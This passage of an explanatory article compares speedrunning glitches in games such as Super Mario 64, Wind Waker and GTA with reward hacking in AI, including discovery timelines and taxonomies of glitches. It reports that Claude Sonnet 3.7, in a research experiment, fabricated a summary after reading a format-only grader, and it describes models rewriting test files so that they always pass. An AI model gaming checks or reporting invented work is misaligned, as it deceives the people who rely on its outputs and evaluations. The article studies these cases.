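# What Speedrunning Glitches Show About the Loopholes Optimizers Find

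## What do a speedrunning glitch and a reward hack have in common?

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game, or part of one, as fast as possible under rules that a community of players has agreed on. Many speedruns depend on glitches, which are behaviours that the game's makers did not intend but that a player can trigger. In artificial intelligence, reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the measure its developers train or test it on without doing what the measure was meant to represent. Glitches and reward hacks are both loopholes because they exploit a difference between what a designer wanted and what the rules, code or score enforce. Speedrunners have looked for loopholes since the 1990s and have documented many in detail. Their record is therefore evidence about which loopholes a determined search finds almost at once and which it finds only after years, a question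 that also matters for AI.

The fastest players of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, a crime game from 2002, once needed about 53 minutes to reach the end credits. Then they found a glitch called Script Stack Underflow, which takes control of the pointer that determines what code the game runs next, and used it to skip to the credits. The record quickly fell to about 12 minutes, according to *Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020).

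The reward hack comes from an experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 a batch of tasks in separate text files, but left the file for an article-summary task empty. The model read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answers, and then invented a summary of the missing article.

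In both cases, a system enforces an objective imperfectly, and a player or model gains from the flaw. The makers of *Vice City* wanted people to play through the story, but the game shows its credits whenever the right code runs. The researchers asked for a summary of a real article, but their script accepted any text of the right shape. The player gained a place on a leaderboard, and the model gained a high score. The model's loophole was easier to find because the researchers had planted it and told the model in the prompt that the check was loose, while the *Vice City* players had no hint.

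The parallel is also imperfect, because a reward hack defeats the wishes of the people who set the score, while the people who keep a speedrunning leaderboard accept glitches and often admire them. Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners play a different game of their own inside the original, so the programmers' intentions do not bind them. On this view, the code works like physics, and a new glitch resembles the Fosbury Flop, the backwards high-jump technique that surprised people but broke no rule. The comparison with reward hacking therefore holds only if we judge both by the original designer's intentions.

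### How speedrunning works

The shooter *Doom* helped start speedrunning in the 1990s. It offered target times for its levels and could save a player's inputs as a small file that others could replay (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025, *We Call This Controller Skip*). By November 2025, speedrun.com, the hobby's main website, hosted over 5.4 million runs and had 2.4 million registered users. *Super Mario 64*, a platform game from 1996, had 49,013 runs in June 2025, more than any other video game, according to Guinness World Records' *Most speedrun videogame*.

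Those counts leave out most of the effort, because runners usually restart after a serious mistake and leaderboards list only completed runs. The *Super Mario Bros.* runner darbian estimated that he had finished the game in less than 2% of his 14,000 runs, or fewer than 280.

Runners mostly compete by posting times to these leaderboards rather than by racing side by side. Each leaderboard belongs to a category with its own rules. In the most common category, Any%, the player may reach the end by any permitted means. A 100% category usually also requires most of the optional objectives. *Super Mario 64* has separate categories for collecting 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 of its stars. TASVideos, an archive of speedruns, notes that each major skip in the game led to a new category with a lower minimum number of stars, so the list of categories is also a rough history of the game's loopholes. Communities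 also create categories that exclude a glitch, as *Vice City* runners did with "no-SSU", so that people can keep enjoying the longer run.

Hemmingsen lists four things that void a run: modified hardware, altered game code, a faked recording, and cheat codes. The ban on cheat codes is the hardest to explain, since they are part of the game's own code and often give the fastest route to the end. Runners can't use a level-select code in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but they can use a glitch that carries the player from near the start of a level to its end. Hemmingsen argues that runners value subverting the designers' intentions, and using a cheat code doesn't do that because the designers put it there on purpose.

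A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, removes the need for human reflexes. Its author usually works in an emulator, a program that imitates a console, and chooses the controller input for each frame, a step of the game's clock that often lasts a sixtieth of a second. Saved states let the author go back and try different inputs. The result is a file of inputs that plays back the same way every time, which TASVideos compares to the paper roll of a player piano. Tool-assisted runs compete only with each other, but their authors often find tricks that human runners later learn.

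The TASVideos archive lists 4,593 published runs and 10,583 submissions. It also records a crude measure of effort, the rerecord count, which TASVideos' *Glossary of terms* defines as the number of times an author loaded a saved state while recording. The mean is 209,499 per run, but this is a poor guide to a typical run because a single run accounts for about three-quarters of the archive's total. That run, 76 seconds of a game called *Sprilo*, averaged about 157,000 rerecords per frame, or roughly 700 million in all, far more than anyone could do by hand.

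Some players spend much of their time on glitch hunting, the search for new glitches. Speedrun.com's guide *Glitch Hunting* describes it as a loop of observing, asking a question, forming a hypothesis, testing it and sharing the result. The guide's author noticed that fruit in the game *Moomin's Tale* made the character jump further, and that the character flickered between falling and landing at the edges of some platforms. The author guessed that a second jump during the flicker might carry the character over a gap that normally blocks the way. After saving the game just before the gap and trying the jump repeatedly, the author got across and skipped part of the level.

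### Specification gaps, proxies and reward hacking

A specification gap is the difference between what a designer wanted and what the rules, code or score enforce. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* describes this gap in games as one between implicit and explicit rules. Players of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* assume an implicit rule that the hero cannot walk through closed doors. The explicit rule in the code is that he usually cannot, but that a well-timed sideways hop in one temple will push him slightly into the wall, from where he can jump through the Door of Time and skip the first three dungeons. Players can break implicit rules but not explicit ones, because explicit rules describe what the program does.

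In AI the gap usually runs through a number. Developers cannot directly measure whether an answer is truthful or useful, so they optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the real goal. It might be a prediction of human ratings, another model's verdict or the result of an automatic test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for the true value of output $y$ given input $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the proxy's score. The proxy gap is then

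$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

Reward hacking occurs when optimization makes a system more likely to produce outputs that maximize $\tilde{r}$ while $r^{\star}$ gets worse. If the two scores share a scale, $\Delta$ is negative for such outputs because the proxy score is higher than the true score. Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the system towards unusual outputs, about which the proxy contains little reliable information, and a high score no longer tends to go with quality.

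This definition is hard to apply because researchers can rarely observe $r^{\star}$. *Countdown-Code* (2026) avoids the problem by using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. The proxy reward is 1 if a test file returns "True". The true reward, which the model never receives in training, compares the answer with the original problem. Since the model can edit the files, it can swap in an easier target or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A reward hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Speedrunners would reject the rewritten test as altered code, so their idea of a legitimate loophole is narrower than the AI researchers' idea of a hack.

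Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues prefer the term "specification gaming" for actions that a model's developers or users did not intend and that score highly on an evaluation function. With "leaderboard" in place of "evaluation function", this is nearly a definition of a useful speedrunning glitch. The condition about intention excludes cheat codes, as the speedrunning ban does, because developers put them in the game deliberately. Some researchers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, but the broader usage, which includes exploits in tests and in deployment, suits a comparison with games better.

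### Four meanings of "discovery"

Discovery cost is the amount of search, in attempts, hours or years, that it takes before someone or something first finds a loophole. That sounds easy to date, but "discovery" can refer to at least four moments:

- **First sighting:** the effect appears, perhaps by accident.
- **Explanation:** someone works out what causes it.
- **Reliable reproduction:** someone can trigger it more or less at will.
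- **Use in a run:** it saves time in a real attempt at a record.

A speedrunning trick can be performed with tools years before a human manages it. In one level of *Super Mario 64*, players ride a magic carpet to reach a star at the top of a house. A trick called "carpetless" saves up to a minute by climbing the house instead. eXputer's *Super Mario 64 Speedrunners Have Figured Out How To Do Carpetless Trick* dates it to 2015, when a player called Xiah performed it with tools. A human did it in 2019 and set a record for that level, but according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario 64 speedrunners find the biggest time save in 20 years*, it was still useless in a full 120-star run because it took so many tries.

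This changed when the player Krithalith found a setup, a fixed series of movements that puts the character in the right position each time. According to Dot Esports' *New special strat leads to barrage of Super Mario 64 speedruns*, Krithalith's setup avoids diagonal movements, which vary between controllers, and uses pauses to get the stick direction right before each wall kick. Records followed, and the runner puncayshun collected a $500 bounty for the first full-game record with the trick, according to Bailey in *Super Mario 64 speedrunner sets the "most cringe world record of all time"*. The discovery date is therefore 2015, 2019 or later, depending on what counts as discovery.

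The delay between finding a glitch and using it in a run can have different causes. In 2016 darbian told Motherboard about two *Super Mario Bros.* tricks that players had once thought possible only with tools. One is a wall jump that requires hitting a particular pixel within a sixtieth of a second. Players needed practice to pull it off, and top runners now manage it at least half the time. The other, the Bullet Bill glitch, takes some luck but is fairly easy to perform. Nobody worked out how to fit it into a run until 2014.

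Some glitches are seen once and never reproduced. In 2013 the runner DOTA_Teabag was playing a *Super Mario 64* level called Tick Tock Clock when Mario suddenly shot up through the floor to a higher platform. In August 2015 another player, Pannenkoek2012, offered $1,000 to anyone who could recreate it (Guinness World Records, *Largest reward offered for a videogame glitch*). Nobody had done so by 2021, according to Nintendo Life's *A rogue space particle could be responsible*. The usual explanation is that a single bit flipped in the number that stores Mario's height. A cosmic ray may have caused the flip, though this is only a theory and some players dispute it. If it is right, players can't reproduce the glitch through skill with a controller.

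The order can also change. *Super Mario 64* players used modified copies of the game to show that an underwater door in the castle moat would open if Mario could run to it within a one-frame window, but they had no way to get him there in the real game. Years later, in 2015, Tyler Kehne identified another glitch that suggested a method. Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed a similar order in the summary task, since it read the scoring script before it tried anything. A system that learns purely by trial and error has to stumble on a hack before the reward can make it more frequent. The fairest starting point for measuring how much effort it takes to find a loophole is therefore the first sighting of a working one, with separate dates for the other moments where the evidence allows.

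### Why the human record is useful

Most games that speedrunners study have stopped changing. Runners use specific versions of the original software, so someone hunting for glitches in *Super Mario 64* today can search the same code that players had in 1996. When someone finds a glitch late in such a game, the delay must be due to how hard the glitch was to reach, how many people were looking and what tools they had. But AI developers often patch a training environment once they notice a hack, which makes it harder to know what a longer search would have found.

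The evidence is also unusually easy to check. Anyone with the right emulator can replay a tool-assisted run from its input file, and a file made on a modified game will not work on the original. Leaderboards, recordings and forum posts help date tricks in human runs. Failed searches leave much less evidence, although *Glitch Hunting* encourages people to share them too.

Human glitch hunters and machine optimizers differ in ways that could affect what each finds. Speedrunners set out to break a game and enjoy doing it, while a model in training may have no such aim, only a reward that shapes its behaviour. Glitch hunters can often inspect a game's memory or code. Some AI systems can read the script that scores them, but others receive only the score. A player may notice something strange on the screen and return to it years later even though it saved no time, whereas a simple reward signal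 reflects only what changes the score. Darbian made over 20,000 attempts between 2014 and 2016, which is a lot for a person, but a computer can make far more.

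## What kinds of glitch do speedrunners exploit?

Glitches are software bugs, so researchers can sort them by the programming mistake behind each one, much as security specialists sort the flaws that let attackers into computers. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) sorts 237 glitches this way from four Nintendo games: the two-dimensional *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) and *Super Mario World* (1990), and the three-dimensional *Super Mario 64* (1996).

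The researchers took their glitches from a fan site, the Super Mario Wiki, and matched each to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Seven kinds of glitch had no suitable entry, so they wrote new ones. They then grouped the entries using an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight groups despite its name. Five of the groups cover all but one of the glitches:

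| Type of fault | *Super Mario Bros.* (32 glitches) | *Super Mario Bros. 3* (54) | *Super Mario World* (36) | *Super Mario 64* (115) | All four (237) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 28% | 41% | 39% | 54% | 45% |
| Error handling | 12% | 20% | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| Input validation | 50% | 28% | 14% | 5% | 18% |
| Code quality | 6% | 9% | 25% | 4% | 9% |
| Level boundaries | 3% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 8% |

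Almost half of the glitches come from *Super Mario 64*, so that game weighs heavily in the totals. If each game counted equally, the share of time and state glitches would fall to 40% and the share of input validation glitches would rise to 24%.

The figures also describe the glitches that fans have written down, and not all of these save time. The wiki's lists include invisible enemies, crashes and a pipe that kills Mario after he enters it. The number of glitches of a given type also doesn't show how much they matter to runners. Only ten of the 237 involve reading or writing past the end of an area of memory, but a memory fault lets players of *Super Mario World* skip to the credits in under a minute.

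### How the glitches work

Time-and-state glitches happen when a game does things in the wrong order or keeps out-of-date information. The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* is an example of the first kind. On every frame, the game moves Mario according to his speed without first checking for obstacles. If he ends up inside a wall, the game pushes him back out, but only after checking whether he can jump. The wall is made of separate bricks, each with a top surface, so if Mario's foot is slightly inside the wall, the game detects a brick under it. A player who presses the jump button at that moment gets an extra jump.

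The MIPS clip in *Super Mario 64* relies on an outdated position check. MIPS is a yellow rabbit that Mario can pick up in the castle basement. While Mario carries it, the game checks that he is inside the permitted area. When he puts it down, the game moves him back a few pixels, because the model of Mario holding a rabbit is bigger than the model of Mario alone. The game doesn't check this movement, so if Mario has his back to a locked door, he passes through it.

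Players first had to get the rabbit, MIPS, to a useful door, but Mario can't open doors while carrying it. According to TASVideos, they found another glitch that left MIPS on both sides of an ordinary door, so Mario could go through and pick it up again. They could then take it to a door that normally requires 30 stars and push through. Together, the two tricks let players finish the game with 16 stars, although runners have since replaced them with faster methods.

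In the same game, Mario can win a race against a character called Koopa the Quick in zero seconds. The race should begin when Mario comes near Koopa and accepts his challenge, but if Mario is in the air at that point, the game waits until he lands. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario 64 glitches* attributes this delay to a text box that appears only once Mario touches the ground. Forward and colleagues describe a route in which Mario passes Koopa and then flies from cannon to cannon until he lands at the finishing flag, where the race starts and ends with a time of zero. The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario 64 (N64)* gives another method, which uses a cap that lets Mario fly. Both methods exploit the delay between triggering the race and starting it.

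The most common single fault in the study, found in 32 glitches, was that the game failed to clear old information. For example, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, he can restart the level still climbing, even though the vine is no longer there.

Error-handling glitches begin when a game enters a situation its programmers didn't plan for. Sometimes players can exploit the game's attempt to fix the problem. In *Super Mario Bros.*, if Mario gets inside a wall, the game moves him backwards until he is out. This works if he ran in facing forwards. But if he turns around just before he enters the wall, moving backwards takes him further in, so the game pushes him through to the other side. Players call this the wall moonwalk and use it to skip sections of the game.

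Forward and colleagues suggest that such glitches are common in games because games are built to keep running after an unusual action. Other software might refuse the action or crash, but a crash in a game would destroy the player's progress. Keeping the game running also gives players more strange situations to explore.

Input-validation glitches occur when a program accepts or converts data without making sure that it is suitable. The best-known example in *Super Mario 64* produces what players call parallel universes. The game stores each of Mario's coordinates as a 32-bit floating-point number, which can be very large. When it checks for floors and ceilings, however, it converts the coordinate to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Larger values wrap around. For a whole-number coordinate $x$, the collision check uses

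$$w(x) = \big((x + 2^{15}) \bmod 2^{16}\big) - 2^{15}.$$

If Mario is at 40,000, the check therefore looks for a floor at −25,536. Adding any multiple of $2^{16}$ (65,536) to the coordinate doesn't change the result, so the level's floors and ceilings repeat endlessly in a grid of invisible copies. The copies have no walls or water and contain few objects.

Mario needs enormous speed to reach one of these copies. According to TASVideos, his speed should be a multiple of $2^{18}$, or 262,144 units per frame, so that players can control where he goes. The game usually divides each frame's movement into four steps, so at that speed each step covers exactly 65,536 units and lands him at the matching point in another copy. His ordinary running speed stays below 50 units per frame. But the game places no effective limit on his backward speed, and each jump adds 45–50% to it if he repeatedly long-jumps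 backwards onto something like a staircase or a rising lift. It would take 22 to 24 jumps to go from 50 to 262,144.

Tool-assisted players finally got through the underwater door in the castle moat this way. Mario can't run into the door in the real moat because he floats, but the moat is empty in a copy of the map. He can run there at the right depth, return to the real map and open the door before he starts to swim. Many players had seen the strange effects of extreme speed before anyone understood them, and *Super Mario 64* usually froze on the original console when they occurred.

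The two smallest groups are code-quality faults and boundary faults. Code-quality faults include missing checks and objects that share behaviour they shouldn't. In one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, a flying bullet can behave like a moving lift. Boundary faults are mistakes in the layout of a level. In *Super Mario 64*, a precise jump from a boundary wall gets Mario onto the castle roof without the 120 stars he should need. A player can look for gaps like this by exploring the edges of the map, whereas the zero-second race requires the right events in the right order.

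### Why did the mix change between games?

Between *Super Mario Bros.* and *Super Mario 64*, the share of input-validation glitches fell from 50% to 5%, and the share of time-and-state glitches rose from 28% to 54%. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers made fewer basic errors as they gained experience and moved from assembly, a language close to the machine's instructions, to the higher-level language C. They also suggest that bigger games had more state to track and so more ways for it to go wrong.

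The games in between only partly support the first explanation. The input-validation share had already dropped to 28% in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, which Nintendo also wrote in assembly, so a change of language can't account for that part of the fall. Experience is more plausible, since Toshihiko Nakago was a programmer on all three two-dimensional games. But the number of these glitches fell only from 16 to 15 between the first two games. Their share fell mainly because fans had recorded many more glitches of other types.

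The number did drop to five in *Super Mario World*. Forward and colleagues attribute the drop to both experience and the use of C, but they give no source for their belief that Nintendo wrote the game in C.

The idea that complexity caused the rise in time-and-state glitches fits the two ends of the series better than the middle. *Super Mario Bros.* has just over 8,000 lines of assembly, while a reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has more than 600,000 lines, mostly in C. The smaller count leaves out data, comments and labels, so the true ratio is uncertain, but *Super Mario 64* is clearly bigger. However, Forward and colleagues describe *Super Mario World* as more complex than *Super Mario Bros. 3*, and it has fewer time-and-state glitches, 14 compared with 22.

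How the researchers divided the work may also have affected the results. One classified the three two-dimensional games and another classified *Super Mario 64*. A third then merged their lists, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The fault behind the MIPS clip and the Koopa race, in which a game acts on an outdated check, accounts for 17 glitches in *Super Mario 64* and none in the other games. Two glitches in the older games have a very similar label, "failure to appropriately recheck condition". Both labels belong to time and state, so swapping one for the other would not change the totals. But if the other researcher had classified those 17 glitches and put them in a different group, the *Super Mario 64* share would be 39%, the same as for *World*.

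These judgements are hard to check because the team worked from what the glitches look like in play. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games. They said they lacked the skill to reproduce the glitches in *Super Mario 64*, so they relied on videos and written descriptions. They also chose not to look for causes in the reconstructed source code, although they used it to count lines.

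A game's code can show the cause of a glitch when a video can't. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* traces a speed glitch that occurs when Mario rides a shell to a function that limits his forward speed to 64 but not his backward speed. Someone watching the screen would see only that Mario was going too fast. Forward and colleagues acknowledge that their error-handling group in particular may contain glitches that belong in other groups, since a strange reaction on screen could have many causes.

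The counts also depend on how hard people have searched each game. The study counts only glitches that people had found and recorded by 2024, so a type that is hard to find will look rare in a game that few people have searched. *Super Mario 64* may have more recorded time-and-state glitches because it contains more of them, or because its players have looked harder. Discovery dates would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't relate the type of glitch to when players found it.

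### Other ways to sort glitches

Earlier researchers covered more games in less technical detail. Bainbridge and Bainbridge (2007), in *Creative Uses of Software Errors*, collected 751 glitches from 155 games and suggested a cause for 580 of them. Their ten categories are broad. One, "bad code", covers many kinds of general programming error that Forward and colleagues would label separately.

Lewis and colleagues sorted bugs by how they appear in play and did not try to identify causes. They worked mainly from gameplay videos and articles about players' complaints. *We'll Fix It in Post* (2021), a study of the update notes developers publish with bug fixes, found that Lewis and colleagues' scheme missed subtler bugs. The Super Mario Wiki probably has a similar bias, because fans are more likely to record a glitch if it looks odd or does something useful.

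Even so, all three schemes include two types of glitch. In the first, characters or objects end up where they shouldn't be. Forward and colleagues think this type is specific to games because most software has no space to move around in. In the second, the game responds strangely to an unusual situation. This overlap across many games makes it less likely that either type is peculiar to Mario.

*Wrong Warping, Sequence Breaking, and Running through Code* (Newman, 2019) classifies what speedrunners do in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, an adventure game whose hero is called Link. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) summarizes one of Newman's categories, "hidden affordances", as ways to get the most out of features that the designers included on purpose. For example, Link moves faster backwards than forwards, so runners spend much of the game walking backwards.

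"Exploiting inconsistencies" means using programming errors, such as those that let Link pass through walls. "Manipulation and reconstruction" means using knowledge of the game's inner workings to connect parts of it that should be separate. In one such trick, Reverse Bottle Adventure, a player carries out a specific series of actions to add or remove an item according to the ID number or quantity of another item in Link's inventory. Groß and colleagues count these last two types as glitches but not hidden affordances.

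Newman's scheme is more informative than the others about what a player needs to know. Anyone can discover by trying it that walking backwards is faster, but planning Reverse Bottle Adventure would be hard without knowing about the item numbers. The scheme still doesn't reliably show the order in which glitches were discovered, because players can find an effect by accident long before they understand it, as they did with parallel universes.

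Scully-Blaker distinguished the implicit rules that players assume from the explicit rules in the code. He also proposed two types of run. A "finesse run" plays the game roughly as intended but extremely efficiently, while a "deconstructive run" uses glitches to break the game's planned sequence. His example of the first was a *Super Mario Bros.* run of 4 minutes 58 seconds, and his example of the second was a *Super Mario 64* run of 6 minutes 41 seconds with no stars. Groß and colleagues treat these types as two ends of a range. That seems right, since even the *Super Mario Bros.* run exploited errors in the areas where enemies can touch Mario.

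### How can players tell what a designer intended?

All these schemes depend to some extent on knowing what a game's designers wanted, which is also a problem for speedrunners when they write rules for "glitchless" categories. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* examines this problem using *Ocarina of Time*, where many useful techniques are neither ordinary play nor obvious programming errors.

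If Link dies, for instance, the game revives him at one of several fixed places, so runners sometimes kill him on purpose to avoid a long walk. If he jumps from a ledge while holding a bomb that is about to explode, the blast carries him further. The designers clearly meant Link to revive after death and bombs to push him, but they presumably did not mean players to travel this way.

Ricksand borrows a distinction between glitches and exploits from a YouTuber called EZScape. Both have unintended results, but a glitch is an unintended mechanic and an exploit is an intended one. By this definition, deliberately dying in order to travel is an exploit and walking through a solid wall is a glitch. The distinction matters for reward hacking too, because a system can get an unearned score from a rule that works as its developers wrote it.

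Ricksand thinks implicit rules are a poor guide to what designers intended, because it is unclear who the "average player" is or what that player would assume about a fantasy world. Scully-Blaker's example of an implicit rule was that Link can't pass through solid objects, but one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of solid-looking walls that he has to walk through. Explicit rules don't help either, because the code permits glitches, exploits and cheat codes alike.

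Ricksand then tries three theories from the philosophy of sport:

- Formalism holds that a game is nothing more than its rules. If the code is the rulebook, everything that it allows is legal, including cheat codes.
- Conventionalism makes the rules depend partly on what players agree. This matches what speedrunners do, but it means that the same run could set a record one year and break the rules the next.
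- Interpretivism appeals to the best account of what a game is for. It rules out cheat codes, but it would also rule out most exploits, since the point of dying in a game is that players should try to avoid it.

Ricksand also compares exploits to deliberate fouls in basketball, where a team accepts a penalty to gain an advantage. A player who kills Link to move him across the map expects the game to register the death. In a trick from another Zelda game, *The Wind Waker*, however, Link runs out of health but picks up a healing item before the game registers his death. Ricksand considers that cheating because it depends on the game failing to detect what happened. But many exploits carry no penalty, so the comparison covers only some of them.

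Ricksand's own proposal is to judge techniques by what is true in the game's fictional world. A glitchless run may use any technique that doesn't contradict how that world works. Bombs push people in Link's world, so the bomb jump is allowed. Link may also visit places out of the usual order, because nothing in his world requires him to follow it. Characters in most stories aren't invincible, so invincibility cheat codes are banned. Ricksand accepts that the rule doesn't work for abstract games, which have no fictional world, and that some cases remain unclear. For example, fans could argue that a glitch in a fantasy game is magic.

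Groß and colleagues object that the rule doesn't cover technical glitches that have no visible effect in the game world. They also argue that what is true in a story depends partly on its audience, so Ricksand has replaced one arbitrary standard with another. Their objection is persuasive for borderline cases, but the rule still gives clear answers in many ordinary cases.

Players tend to decide what counts as a glitch through votes and lists. The *Ocarina of Time* community voted on which techniques to allow and still ended up with two versions of its glitchless category, one stricter than the other. On its *Super Mario 64* page, TASVideos separates "tricks" from "glitches" by whether they abuse the game's mechanics, but warns that these definitions apply only to that page.

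In *Submission #9546*, Eumeus14 quotes the glitchless rule for *Majora's Mask*, another Zelda game, which only requires players to finish without using any banned technique. The long list of banned techniques includes general entries such as "Clipping" and "Out of Bounds" and named tricks such as "Flying Zora" and "Weirdshot". A new technique that fits none of the entries is legal until the community adds it.

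## Which glitches were found quickly, and which took decades?

Players tend to find a glitch quickly if something they would do anyway can set it off. Glitches that take decades to find usually need a combination of actions that nobody would try without a specific reason. Both patterns have exceptions, and the dates are least reliable for early finds because players often made them before anyone was keeping records.

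The eleven cases below are ordered roughly from shortest delay to longest. A blank cell means no documented date. The fault types come from Forward and colleagues, who studied only four Mario games, so most of the labels are approximate. The dates for *The Lost Levels*, the 1986 sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, come from *Mario's Next ACE*, in the speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, and from the notes in *Submission #9613*, a tool-assisted run by alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025).

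| Glitch and game | Release | First sighting | Explanation | Reliable reproduction | Use in a run | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony jump, *Quake* | 1996 | | | | | Level boundaries |
| MissingNo., *Pokémon Red* and *Blue* | 1998 (US) | By May 1999 | | | | Time and state |
| Minus World, *Super Mario Bros.* | 1985 | By December 1988 | | By December 1988 | | Error handling |
| Barrier Skip, *The Wind Waker HD* | 2013 | August 2016 | April 2017 | April 2017 | April 2017 | Level boundaries |
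| Zombie Hovering, *The Wind Waker* | 2002 | August 2007 | | June 2010 | | Time and state |
| Barrier Skip, *The Wind Waker* (original) | 2002 | July 2019 | May 2016 (as a theory) | July 2019 | July 2019 | Input validation |
| Upwarp, *Super Mario 64* | 1996 | September 2013 | Disputed | Never | Never | Probably hardware |
| Script jump, *GTA: San Andreas* (Windows Store) | | 2019 | | | | Time and state |
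| Script jump, *GTA: San Andreas* (original PC) | 2005 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Time and state |
| Crash in the final level, *The Lost Levels* | 1986 | 13 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 | 1 April 2025 (with tools) | Input validation |
| Code execution, *Super Mario Bros.* | 1985 | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | With tools only | Input validation |

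### Early finds

One level of the shooter *Quake* sends the player through a maze of corridors and water to collect two keys. O'Reilly's *Sequence-Break Quake* describes a much shorter route: the player can jump from a balcony near the start to another near the exit. This route takes ten seconds, or seven with a movement trick called bunnyhopping. The level's author, John Romero, had overlooked the jump.

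The Minus World is a broken level in *Super Mario Bros.* To reach it, the player pushes Mario through the bricks between the end of World 1-2 and a hidden room of pipes. If he enters a pipe before the game has finished setting up the room, he arrives in a level labelled "World -1", which in the cartridge version is underwater and loops forever. The magazine *Nintendo Power* described it in December 1988, according to Bitmap Books' *From Glitches to Gold*. The game had come out in Japan three years earlier, and players had probably reached the level before the magazine described it.

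*Nintendo Power* documented MissingNo., a glitched creature in *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, in May 1999, less than a year after the games' American release. Players meet it by watching a man demonstrate how to catch a Pokémon, then flying to a certain island and swimming along its coast. The encounter scrambles some graphics and adds 128 to the quantity of the sixth item in the player's bag.

Players could find all three glitches without reading the code, because each one starts from something they do constantly, such as jumping or travelling around the map, and the results are hard to miss.

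### Barrier Skip

In the Zelda game *The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks the bridge between a sunken castle and the final dungeon. Players normally have to complete a long series of quests to pass it. The barrier is too tall to jump over, and the game knocks Link back if he gets into the space behind it.

Players spent years trying anyway. According to the discovery log on ZeldaSpeedRuns, a community site, a player called MajoraMIM got behind the first of the barrier's invisible walls in June 2010. In October 2012 another player, abahbob, tested a theory that involved faking Link's death. By 2016 people had offered a bounty of at least $800 for a working skip, according to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*, and had made many fake videos of one.

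The hoaxes made players doubt a real skip when one appeared. In August 2016 Girtana1, who was playing the 2013 high-definition remaster, posted a video of Link on the far side of the barrier. The video didn't show how Link got there, and other players were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. Then LinkOscuro also broke through, using Item Sliding, a recently discovered glitch that exists only in the remaster and lets Link build up enormous speed.

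Nobody could repeat the skip reliably until April 2017, when Girtana1 did it again while a program was recording his controller inputs, according to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*. Other players used that data to work out a fairly consistent method, which was to line Link up with a nearby wall and then slide him into the barrier at high speed. The player gymnast86 soon used it in a run that completed every dungeon and still beat the old Any% record by nearly 30 seconds.

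This didn't help players of the original 2002 game, which has no Item Sliding. They eventually got past the barrier by keeping the game from loading it. In May 2016, dragonbane0 had suggested using up so much memory that the game would have to leave objects out. Players already knew of a glitch that could help fill the memory, but they had no quick way to fill it.

On 27 June 2019, R3D found a bug that left an arrow stuck in Link's hand. LegendofLinkk repeated it on 2 July and got endless arrows, which dragonbane0 used three days later to get past the barrier. Kotaku Australia explains that players fire arrows inside the castle until the game starts removing other things to make room. The arrows remain when Link goes outside, so the barrier is missing and he can walk across the bridge.

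The Any% record had stood at 3 hours 48 minutes for a year. It fell by 19 minutes on 12 July and reached 1 hour 15 minutes on 28 July.

Barrier Skip has separate histories in the original game and the remaster, which Forward and colleagues combine when they say it took years to happen by accident and then more years to reproduce. In the remaster, players reproduced the accident after about eight months. In the original, they predicted the right approach three years before they could carry it out, and the last step took eight days once someone found the arrow bug.

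### The *San Andreas* script jump

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* controls its story with a script, a long list of instructions. A trick called Arbitrary Jump in Script (AJS) makes the game jump to a different place in that list, such as the start of the final mission. It resembles the *Vice City* glitch that skips to the credits.

Players have had to find AJS separately for each version of the game. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Grand Theft Auto* dates the first discovery to 2019. That method works only in the Windows Store version. Its finder, Powdinet, had looked for something like it on and off for three years, according to PC Gamer's *New GTA*. Powdinet used it to cut the record from 3 hours 52 minutes to just under 26 minutes. Players found a different method for the remastered "Definitive Edition" in 2025. In late January 2026, they found one for the original PC version,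 more than 20 years after its release, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 21 years GTA San Andreas speedrunners discover a wild 31-step skip*.

In the 2026 method, the player first wins $10,000 by betting on horses. A precisely timed glitch during one mission then makes the game start its main script a second time, so two copies run at once. As a side effect, motorbike stunts cost money instead of earning it, which lets the player go into debt. The debt breaks the limits on casino bets. The player then places three bets of exact sizes, which put numbers into memory that the game later reads as instructions to wait 15 seconds and then go to the final mission.

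Most of the remaining steps get the game to read those numbers. They include sinking a bike in a lake eight times, walking through an invisible world and starting missions from both copies of the script. One drive leaves about a third of a second to spare.

The runner creezyful used the trick to finish in 53 minutes 46 seconds, beating the previous record of about 2 hours 51 minutes. The community then split the leaderboard into runs with and without AJS, as it had for the other versions.

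### Code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*

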